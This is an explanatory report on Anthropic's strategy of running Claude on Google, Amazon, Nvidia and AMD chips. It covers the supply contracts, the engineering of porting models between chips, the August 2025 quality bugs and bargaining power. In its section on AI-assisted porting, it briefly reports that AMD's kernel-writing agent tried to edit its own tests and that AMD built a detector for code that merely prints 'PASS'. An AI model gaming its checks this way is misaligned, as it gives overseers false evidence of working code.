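# Anthropic's multi-chip strategy: running Claude on Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and Nvidia GPUs

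## What is the strategy, and how did it develop from 2023 to 2026?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models, runs those models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and, under an agreement of July 2026, AMD. Keeping Claude working on chips of quite different design takes extra engineering, but it lets Anthropic get computing power from more sellers. A developer that writes its software for one vendor's chips has to accept that vendor's prices and delivery dates. Anthropic called this approach its "unique compute strategy" in October 2025, though it is less unusual now. OpenAI, its main rival, has committed to 6 gigawatts (GW) of AMD chips and is developing its own chip with the US company Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The gigawatt is a unit of electrical power that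 the industry uses to measure the size of data centres.

### The chips, and how Anthropic gets them

All of these chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose accelerators that many companies install in their data centres. Google's accelerator is the tensor processing unit (TPU). Google owns the TPU's architecture and software, Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can make, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the chip. Amazon's accelerator is Trainium, which its subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs. Anthropic has some influence on that design. Amazon reports that its engineers and Anthropic's talk almost daily about tuning current Trainium chips and about the architecture of the next ones.

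Anthropic needs accelerators for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer users. A single request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites far more easily than it can split a training run. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that most of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

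Anthropic owns very little of this hardware and mostly rents it from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. These providers were still its main source in June 2026, according to 董, in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and house them in dedicated facilities, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes one such lease, under which an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees for equipment. Outright purchases are small by comparison. Anthropic spent $482 million on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Deals that headlines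 describe as Anthropic "buying" gigawatts are therefore usually commitments to pay for their use over several years.

### The agreements

Anthropic's early chip agreements came with investments. In February 2023 Anthropic announced that it had chosen Google Cloud as its cloud provider and would train and deploy its models on clusters of TPUs and GPUs. Google had just invested about $300 million in the company, according to press reports. That September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic in turn made AWS its primary cloud provider and committed to building future models on Trainium and Inferentia, an Amazon chip for inference. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion, and Anthropic also named AWS its primary training partner.

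The largest product of the Amazon partnership is Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips in several US data centres. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. Amazon says Rainier has nearly half a million chips and claims that no AI cluster in the world was larger when it launched. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that tracks data centres by satellite, found that AWS was finishing well over a gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic, which supports at least the scale of the construction.

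Google returned in October 2025 with an offer of up to one million TPUs. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia joined, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Demand then exceeded supply. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Anthropic conceded that month that the growth had hurt reliability and performance for subscribers at peak hours. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company "scrambled" for capacity because it had not expected so much demand for its coding and office products.

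The SpaceX deal of May 2026 fits that account best. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had Nvidia GPUs at its Colossus data centres that it could rent out quickly. Further agreements followed, and by October they allowed for up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that the bill will come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity.

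AMD became the fourth chip maker in Anthropic's strategy in July. AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 GW of its MI450 GPUs and that the two companies would use Claude to improve AMD's chip software. In August Anthropic turned to much smaller cloud companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, covered its contract with Volta. According to Forkast, Volta's site in Norway will supply 133 megawatts (MW) of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, covered a larger contract with Nscale. According to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026), the Nscale contract and a deal with the cloud company Lambda are also for Vera Rubin systems.

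| Date | Supplier | Chip | Capacity | Money | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Google Cloud | TPUs, GPUs | Undisclosed | Google invests about $300m (press reports) | Google Cloud is its chosen cloud provider |
| Sep 2023 | Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Undisclosed | Amazon invests up to $4bn | AWS is its primary cloud provider |
| Nov 2024 | Amazon | Trainium | Undisclosed | Amazon invests another $4bn | AWS is also its primary training partner |
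| Oct 2025 | Google Cloud | Up to 1 million TPUs | Well over 1 GW in 2026 | "Tens of billions of dollars" | A "diversified approach" with three chip platforms |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW | $30bn to Azure; the two invest up to $15bn | Claude will be on all three big clouds |
| Apr 2026 | Google, Broadcom | TPUs | About 3.5 GW from 2027 (Broadcom's figure) | Undisclosed | It can match work to the best-suited chip |
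| Apr 2026 | Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW, nearly 1 GW of it by end of 2026 | Over $100bn in ten years; Amazon invests $5bn, perhaps $20bn more | A "diversified hardware strategy" |
| May–Oct 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | – | Up to $120.5bn through 2029 | More capacity "in the near term" |
| Jul 2026 | AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 GW, starting in first half of 2027 | AMD invests up to $5bn | Claude will help tune AMD's software |
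| Aug 2026 | Volta | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 133 MW | $10bn over six years | – |
| Aug 2026 | Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 460 MW | $45bn over six years (press reports) | – |
| Oct 2026 | Share prospectus | All four kinds | – | – | It runs its capacity as one pool |

The TPU figure for April 2026 is uncertain. Anthropic said only "multiple gigawatts", and the 3.5 GW figure comes from a Broadcom securities filing. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the agreement with Google and Broadcom at 5 GW when it announced its Series H funding round in May. Broadcom may have counted only the chips it supplies.

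The table also leaves out some smaller suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with its partners' filings. It found an $11.6 billion agreement with Akamai, best known for delivering web content, and a tie to the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic does not appear to have announced another chip agreement since then.

### How the stated reason changed

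In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic presented each supplier separately. In its October 2025 announcement it grouped three of them into one approach and gave a partly diplomatic reason, that using several platforms let it keep improving Claude "while maintaining strong partnerships across the industry". It also assured Amazon that it was still the primary training partner. The economic argument came from Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, which was the seller. He attributed the order to the price-performance that Anthropic's teams had seen with TPUs "for several years".

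By April 2026, Anthropic's argument for running Claude on several kinds of chips was technical. It wrote that using a range of hardware "means we can match workloads to the chips best suited for them", which gives customers better performance and greater resilience (Anthropic, 2026). It did not say which workloads suit which chips, or how much it gains by matching them.

The third version is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, the filing describes capacity from all partners as a single pool. Anthropic's own software, the orchestration layer, assigns work within that pool by price, performance and other factors. In the same article, the industry analyst Patrick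 Moorhead says that the practice is not new for Anthropic, but that the company now presents it to investors as a core strength.

The third version is worth reading with some care because its audience was investors. In it, Anthropic listed AMD GPUs among the four kinds of chip on which it trains and serves Claude, yet the first MI450s are not due until 2027. Either Anthropic already runs some earlier AMD chips, or its use of AMD was still a plan in October 2026.

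### Was there a plan in 2023?

Anthropic probably did not have much of a multi-chip strategy in 2023. Its agreements that year with Google and Amazon each paired an investment with a promise to use the investor's chips, and neither company had an interest in Anthropic using the other's. SemiAnalysis saw the Amazon deal as the opposite of diversification, writing that Anthropic was "effectively betting it all". That judgment rested partly on what SemiAnalysis itself labelled as rumours about clawback terms and transfers of intellectual property.

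The pattern has also lasted. Google, Amazon and AMD each invested in Anthropic, or promised to, around the time Anthropic first committed to their chips. Nvidia is a partial exception, since Anthropic was using its GPUs well before Nvidia invested. The contracts with SpaceX, Volta and Nscale look like plain rentals, all for Nvidia hardware, which is what most independent cloud companies rent out.

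Still, investment explains only part of the strategy. After Amazon became the larger backer, Anthropic could have dropped its TPU work and avoided supporting a second custom chip. It continued that work, and in 2025 it was able to order up to a million TPUs. Sales gave it another reason to stay on several platforms. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon reports that Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, runs most of its inference on Trainium. A developer that wants to sell widely on Bedrock therefore has good reason to make its model run on that chip. Anthropic most likely adopted the different chips because of investment, then learned over the next two years how useful it was to have them, especially once it ran short of computing power in 2026.

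### Announced, contracted and running

Most of the gigawatt figures in the table are upper limits. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites The Information's count of 14.8 GW and $517 billion in agreements between October 2025 and early September 2026, on top of 1 to 2 GW that Anthropic had reserved earlier. Because this count adds up "up to" figures, it overstates what Anthropic is sure to receive.

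Anthropic's promised spending in the Amazon agreement is far below what the stated capacity would cost at recent Nvidia prices. 22V Research puts recent contracts for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, 5 GW for ten years would cost $800 billion, but Anthropic has promised Amazon a little over $100 billion. Trainium is supposed to be cheaper than Nvidia's chips, and the capacity will arrive in stages, but neither comes close to explaining an eightfold gap. The $100 billion is best understood as minimum spending and the 5 GW as maximum capacity.

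*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, according to the amended prospectus, Anthropic owes its three big cloud providers minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity. The minimum is $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The Google minimum is well below the $200 billion over five years that The Information reported in the spring. Anthropic also expects to need $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but it leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments.

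Even contracted capacity may not be delivered. Broadcom's 3.5 GW is conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial performance. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of roughly $895 billion in total commitments either depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing, or can be terminated.

The capacity actually running is much smaller, and Anthropic has published only partial figures for it. In April 2026 it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, about twice the number that Amazon gives for Project Rainier. For 2026 it expected nearly 1 GW of new Trainium capacity and well over 1 GW of TPUs. If all of that arrived on time, Amazon and Google would have switched on a little over 2 GW by the end of the year, roughly a seventh of The Information's total. SpaceX and Azure would add some capacity. The Broadcom TPUs and the AMD GPUs do not start until 2027.

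22V Research estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that Broadcom's custom chips, which for Anthropic are TPUs, will exceed 70% by the end of the decade. If that is right, Anthropic will still use four kinds of chip in 2030 but will rely on TPUs for most of its computing.

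## How can one model run on different makers' chips, and what goes wrong?

A trained model consists of its weights and a program that does arithmetic with them. Anthropic can copy the weights to any data centre as a file. The program is harder to move, because code for a TPU does not run on an Nvidia GPU. To serve Claude on several kinds of chip, Anthropic has to maintain several versions of the program and check that they all give equally good answers.

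### What engineers have to redo

Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which lets them describe the mathematics without specifying a chip. A compiler then turns that description into instructions for the chip. TPUs use Google's XLA compiler, usually with JAX. Trainium uses Amazon's Neuron software, which accepts PyTorch and JAX. Nvidia has CUDA, a collection of compilers, libraries and tools that it has extended since 2006, and AMD has ROCm. Switching compilers is often enough to get a model running, though slowly.

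A model's speed depends on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on one kind of chip. Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the matrices are far too big for the fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. A kernel therefore cuts them into tiles and loads the next tile while the chip multiplies the current one. The best tile size depends on the chip. TPUs and Trainium pass data through a fixed grid of multipliers, while Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, so a good kernel for one design is no use on the other. Engineers write Trainium kernels in the Neuron Kernel Interface, which gives them direct control of the chip's memory and arithmetic units.

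This work is easier when the maker documents its chip. Nvidia tries to obscure its GPUs' instruction set, the lowest-level commands the chips carry out. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told Semafor in 2025 that the company had hired engineers to reverse-engineer it. Amazon agreed to open Trainium's instruction set, which Brown called a key benefit of the switch.

Engineers also have to split a large model across many chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 256 sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. Each GPU has to hold 32 experts when the model is split across 8 GPUs, but only 4 when it is split across 64, which leaves much more memory for users' requests. The 64-way split works well only if the links between GPUs are fast. Nvidia's current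 racks connect 72 GPUs through switches, so every GPU can reach every other equally quickly. AMD's MI355X connects only 8 GPUs directly, so a wider split has to use the slower network between servers. A TPU has direct links to six neighbours, so engineers try to put the parts of the model that exchange the most data on neighbouring chips.

The network needs its own software, which combines the partial results from all the chips. Many companies also process a user's prompt on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, so they have to move the intermediate results between the two. For DeepSeek-R1, Shan and colleagues estimate that these results total about 290 megabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

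Number formats differ too. Companies often shrink weights to 4 bits each to save memory, and let a block of weights share a scaling factor to preserve accuracy. Nvidia's 4-bit format uses blocks of 16 weights. AMD's MI355X supports only a coarser format, with blocks of 32 and scaling factors that must be powers of two. Anyone moving a 4-bit model from Nvidia to the MI355X has to convert the weights and check whether the coarser rounding has made the model worse.

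That check is hard because the outputs of two chips almost never match exactly. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. Engineers have to decide how much difference is harmless and then test the model on benchmarks. Some errors appear only under particular conditions. Shan and colleagues describe a bug in an AMD kernel that made DeepSeek-R1 give fluent but wrong answers when the server was handling few requests, and the model scored zero on a set of school mathematics problems. AMD patched the bug in June 2026, but with exactly 64 simultaneous requests the score still dropped to about 80%, compared with 94% at every other load.

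### Why the best chip depends on the task

To generate a token, a chip has to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. The minimum time for this step is the number of bytes read divided by the chip's memory bandwidth. Amazon's specification for Trainium3 gives a bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second (TB/s), so a hypothetical model with 100 GB of active weights would need at least 100 GB ÷ 4,900 GB/s = 0.0204 seconds per step. A single user would get at most 49 tokens per second.

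The table repeats the calculation for the other chips. The TPU and Trainium figures are from the makers' specifications, and the Nvidia and AMD bandwidths are from Shan and colleagues.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Minimum time per step | Fast links | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, 7th generation (Ironwood) | 7.4 TB/s | 13.5 ms | Up to 9,216 chips, each with six neighbours | JAX, XLA |
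| Amazon Trainium3 | 4.9 TB/s | 20.4 ms | Up to 144 chips through switches | Neuron, Neuron Kernel Interface |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 TB/s | 4.5 ms | 72 GPUs through switches | CUDA |
| AMD MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | 4.3 ms | 72 GPUs through Ethernet switches | ROCm |

The comparison is a little unfair to Google and Amazon, whose chips here date from 2025. Nvidia's previous generation, the GB200, has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and would need 12.5 ms, about the same as the TPU.

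In practice, providers batch requests, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them for the whole batch. A Trainium3 with 100 requests in a batch would still need about 20 ms per step, but it would produce 4,900 tokens per second in total. Larger batches increase total output until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If the invented model uses 8-bit weights, it has 100 billion of them, and each token takes about 200 billion operations. At its peak of 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, Rubin could process roughly 400 requests per batch before the arithmetic took longer than reading the weights. The real limit is lower, since the chip also has to read each request's own intermediate results, and in a model with experts a bigger batch uses more of the weights.

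Splitting the model across chips instead gives each user faster responses. With eight Trainium3 chips, each chip reads 12.5 GB, and the minimum time per token falls to 2.6 ms, plus the time the chips spend exchanging results. The cost per token does not fall, because eight chips are now busy.

By contrast, all the tokens in a prompt are known in advance, so a chip processing the prompt can handle thousands of them each time it reads the weights. How fast the chip can do arithmetic then limits the processing speed. The same is true of pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

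A weaker chip can be the better buy for some work. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares the GB200 with Trainium2, the older chip that Anthropic uses in very large numbers. The GB200 performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 667 trillion for Trainium2. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, at 8 TB/s against 2.9. If Trainium2 cost 30% as much to use as the GB200 (an invented price), each dollar would buy 21% more bandwidth on Trainium2 but 11% less arithmetic. At those prices, a company would get more for its money by generating text on Trainium2 and processing prompts on the GB200.

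The SemiAnalysis cost model supports this. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that Nvidia was well ahead on the cost of arithmetic for training, but that Trainium2 was highly competitive on the cost of memory bandwidth and of generating tokens. They argue that this suited Anthropic because it uses reinforcement learning heavily. In this training, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so much of the computing goes into generating text.

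### Which chips did which work

The public record is incomplete. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, lists hardware from Amazon and Google and the software tools PyTorch, JAX and Triton. JAX suggests TPUs, and Triton, a language for writing kernels, suggests GPUs. This fits Semafor's report that Anthropic trained its earlier models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs and would train the next one on Amazon's Project Rainier. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed Google Cloud was handling most of Anthropic's inference, while Amazon's new data centres for the company were meant for training. These are outside estimates, and the split may have changed a good deal since.

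Anthropic may have done much more to help design Trainium than hold the regular talks that Amazon reports. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic was "heavily involved" in the design and was using Annapurna Labs almost as its own chip designer. They believe Anthropic influenced the move to switches between chips in the generation after Trainium2. There is better evidence for a smaller contribution. Gadi Hutt, a director at Annapurna, told Semafor on the record that Annapurna once lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium for a weekend, and an Anthropic employee found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down. Anthropic's influence is probably real, since it uses far more Trainium chips than any other outside customer, but most of the detail comes from one research firm.

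The chips in the single pool of capacity that Anthropic's prospectus describes cannot be completely interchangeable. The orchestration layer can send a request only to chips that already run the requested model well. Moving a half-finished answer to another kind of chip would mean transferring and converting its intermediate results, and a long training run is even harder to move. New inference requests and smaller research jobs are probably the easiest to assign to different kinds of chips.

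### The failures of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had gotten worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

The most widespread problem was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got several poor answers in a row. On Amazon's Bedrock the error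 peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API, the service through which developers use Claude. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code. According to InfoQ (2025), this affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not say what percentage of requests was affected.

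The third bug was in the XLA compiler for TPUs. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. The cause seemed to be a mismatch in number formats: some steps used 16-bit numbers, while XLA had converted others to 32-bit, so the steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the fast, approximate method that the TPUs used to find the most likely tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning debugging tools on or off could make the error appear or disappear.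 Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5, and its *Model output quality* (2025) incident page later added Opus 3.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried them on small groups of servers first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it hard to find examples. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

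Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the bad TPU configuration. It replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the live servers, and build better tools for investigating complaints. The routing fix took longest to reach everyone. FAUN.dev, a news site for developers, reports that it was completed on 16 September on Google Cloud and 18 September on Bedrock.

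The routing error didn't come from using several kinds of chip. It confused the servers for long and short prompts, which could have happened on Nvidia GPUs alone. The other two bugs were specific to TPUs, so an Nvidia-only company would have avoided them, but a TPU-only company could have had both. Using several kinds of chip did the clearest harm by mixing up the symptoms, which made the bugs harder to diagnose. It also requires more testing, because Anthropic has to check each change on every platform.

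Quality can also decline for reasons unrelated to hardware. When users complained again in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problem to three product changes and found the inference systems unaffected.

### Can Claude do the porting?

Brown told Semafor in 2025 that designing for more than one chip was "a huge cost". A year later, on stage with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, in AMD's keynote *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Brown described an easier experience. AMD had given Anthropic a rack of MI355X GPUs to evaluate. Anthropic expected a long project, but one engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to get the machine running and left Claude to work over the weekend. The speed of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept rising until Monday. Su said that AMD had wanted to help, but Anthropic did not need it.

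Both companies had reasons to make this sound easy. AMD had announced its deal with Anthropic the day before, and Anthropic markets Claude for programming. A more precise version of the claim followed in November, in a presentation to investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that the work took about three days instead of up to 12 months, and that the model wrote almost all of the kernels. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) points out that the three days covered only getting prompt processing for one model to a useful speed. Generating answers is limited by memory bandwidth and needs different tuning, and training needs additional kernels. If the 12 months refers to a complete port, the two figures are not comparable.

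The port helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus lists AMD chips among those the company uses, months before the first MI450s arrive. In July, AMD mentioned Anthropic's "existing use" of the MI355X, though neither company has said how many Anthropic runs.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that the saving on kernels is real. Shan and colleagues used AI agents to get new models running on AMD chips, and say their team of 2.5 engineers could not have worked so fast three to six months earlier. AMD's own kernel-writing agent made one model run about 22% faster on the MI355X.

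Checking the results is now a larger part of the job. AMD's developers had to stop their agent from editing the tests for its kernels, and they built a detector for code that just prints "PASS". Each agent also needs GPUs to test its work on, so some of the money saved on engineers is spent on hardware. Writing kernels faster would not have prevented any of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, all of which the company's tests missed.

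Anthropic will have to repeat much of the work for the MI455X, the chip it has ordered, which has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64. The MI455X also comes in racks of 72 GPUs, and Shan and colleagues found in July that AMD's software for spreading a model's experts across many GPUs did not yet work on it. Once the chips arrive, Anthropic will have to run and train Claude across thousands of them, which will be a much harder test than using one rack over a weekend.

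## Does buying from several suppliers give Anthropic bargaining power?

A supplier lowers its price only if it believes the customer would otherwise take work elsewhere. Suppose a company spends 100 a year with supplier A and could move 30 of that to supplier B, which charges 20% less. B would do the same work for 24, saving the company 6. Moving would cost 3 in engineering and testing, leaving a net gain of 3, so A has to cut its price by 3 to keep the work. That cut is 10% of the spending the company could move, but only 3% of its total bill.

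Now suppose long contracts tie up most of the spending and only 10 can move. The saving falls to 2 but moving still costs 3, so the company would lose money by leaving. If A knows this, it has no reason to offer anything.

Anthropic's engineering lowers the cost of moving between suppliers. If Claude already runs well on B's chips and moving costs only 1, even the smaller move saves money. But engineering can't release Anthropic from a contract or create spare chips, and a cheaper supplier that has sold out gives Anthropic no bargaining power.

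### Has Nvidia lowered its prices?

In the Business Insider report relayed by 凤凰网, analyst Patrick Moorhead said he thinks Nvidia's pricing power is at risk. He argued that a customer that can move work among four platforms has much more leverage than one that can't. But he conceded that switching is still hard, especially for training, that only the largest AI companies can afford it, and that Anthropic still spends billions on Nvidia computing.

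Brad Gastwirth, head of research at the firm Circular Technology, replied in the same report that the strategy poses no serious short-term threat to Nvidia, because having more chips to choose from doesn't remove Nvidia's lead in performance, networking and software. Gastwirth is in effect disputing the 20% in the example, because supplier B isn't really cheaper if Nvidia's chips do enough extra work for the money.

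SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before using any TPUs. SemiAnalysis said Nvidia prefers investing in AI companies to cutting prices, because price cuts would reduce its profit margins and alarm its shareholders. Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic when Anthropic made its $30 billion commitment to Azure, so Anthropic may have received a similar discount. But Nvidia gets shares in return, so the investment is a discount only to the extent that Nvidia overpaid for them. Anthropic's value has risen so much since then that Nvidia probably got a bargain.

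Nvidia has responded publicly by saying its product is better. That month, when news outlets reported that Meta might buy TPUs, Nvidia congratulated Google and called itself "a generation ahead of the industry". It did not immediately comment to Business Insider on Anthropic's prospectus.

Nvidia's recent sales don't suggest it is under much pressure. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for one quarter and reports that the company was tightening the financing terms it gives smaller cloud companies. But The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* reports that Nvidia increasingly depends on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back, and this should help the largest buyers in negotiations. Anthropic, however, mostly rents Nvidia chips from companies such as Microsoft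 and SpaceX, so a price cut by Nvidia would reach those companies first.

No public document shows that any supplier cut its price for Anthropic, though one may have done so privately. Anthropic published several contracts with its prospectus, but Rijo found that it had blacked out the prices per pod of chips, along with the revenue targets and capacity figures that govern its funding.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has paid extra. In the third quarter of 2026 it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that one main cause was $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts. That was about half of its computing bill for the quarter. The company said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year contracts.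 Anthropic could already run Claude on several kinds of chip, but it still had to pay a premium because it needed capacity quickly.

### What the contracts leave free to move

Anthropic could get cheaper computing by signing long contracts, but they take away its ability to leave a supplier. The table combines the terms that *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Sean and Zinner, 2026) reports from the prospectus and its first amendment.

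| Supplier | Amount | Contract runs to | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | June 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

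If Anthropic spends less than its committed minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. Its orchestration layer could shift work from Trainium to TPUs in an afternoon, but the minimum it owes Amazon would stay the same. A threat to switch suppliers is therefore credible only if Anthropic can move its spending as well as its work.

Press totals for these commitments differ widely, mainly because Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so reporters had to add up the parts. Forlini gets $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of agreements to the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for later TPU capacity. That sum leaves out $125.2 billion of rent on chip leases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes leases and gives a total of as much as $750 billion.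 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, a figure it had previously left blank. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best total to use, though it includes the roughly $214 billion that is conditional or that one side can terminate.

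Two details in the Fortune articles need correcting. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025, but Sean dates the Microsoft contract to November 2025, Google's to March 2026 and Amazon's to April 2026. The December date is probably just the end of the accounting year, from which the filing counts new agreements. Kahn writes that Anthropic pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but that sum includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which is a maximum.

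Anthropic's payment schedule leaves it little to bargain over in the next few years. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to pay $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. The remaining commitments, about $381 billion over three and a quarter years, average $117 billion a year. That is three times the rate of its computing bill in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $39 billion a year. Anthropic can bargain freely only over the contracts it can cancel and any growth beyond these commitments.

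Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company commits so early because it has to arrange computing years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring in. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic planned for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. When demand turned out far higher, the company had to buy the expensive short-term capacity.

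The SpaceX contracts give Anthropic the most room to threaten to leave, because they are so large that even an expensive move can pay for itself. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. If another supplier charged 20% less and an emergency move cost $4 billion (both figures are invented), Anthropic would save $7.4 billion a year and recover the cost of moving in under seven months.

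Finding another supplier with that much free capacity is far harder, and SpaceX has the same right to end the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that either company could end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. SpaceX develops its own AI models and might want the chips back. If computing capacity is still scarce next spring, SpaceX's threat to leave will be stronger than Anthropic's.

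A glut of chips would reverse this. Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, warned in October that chip rents could collapse if supply exceeded demand. Anthropic could then cancel its SpaceX contract or demand a lower price, but it would still owe the three big cloud providers their minimum payments.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

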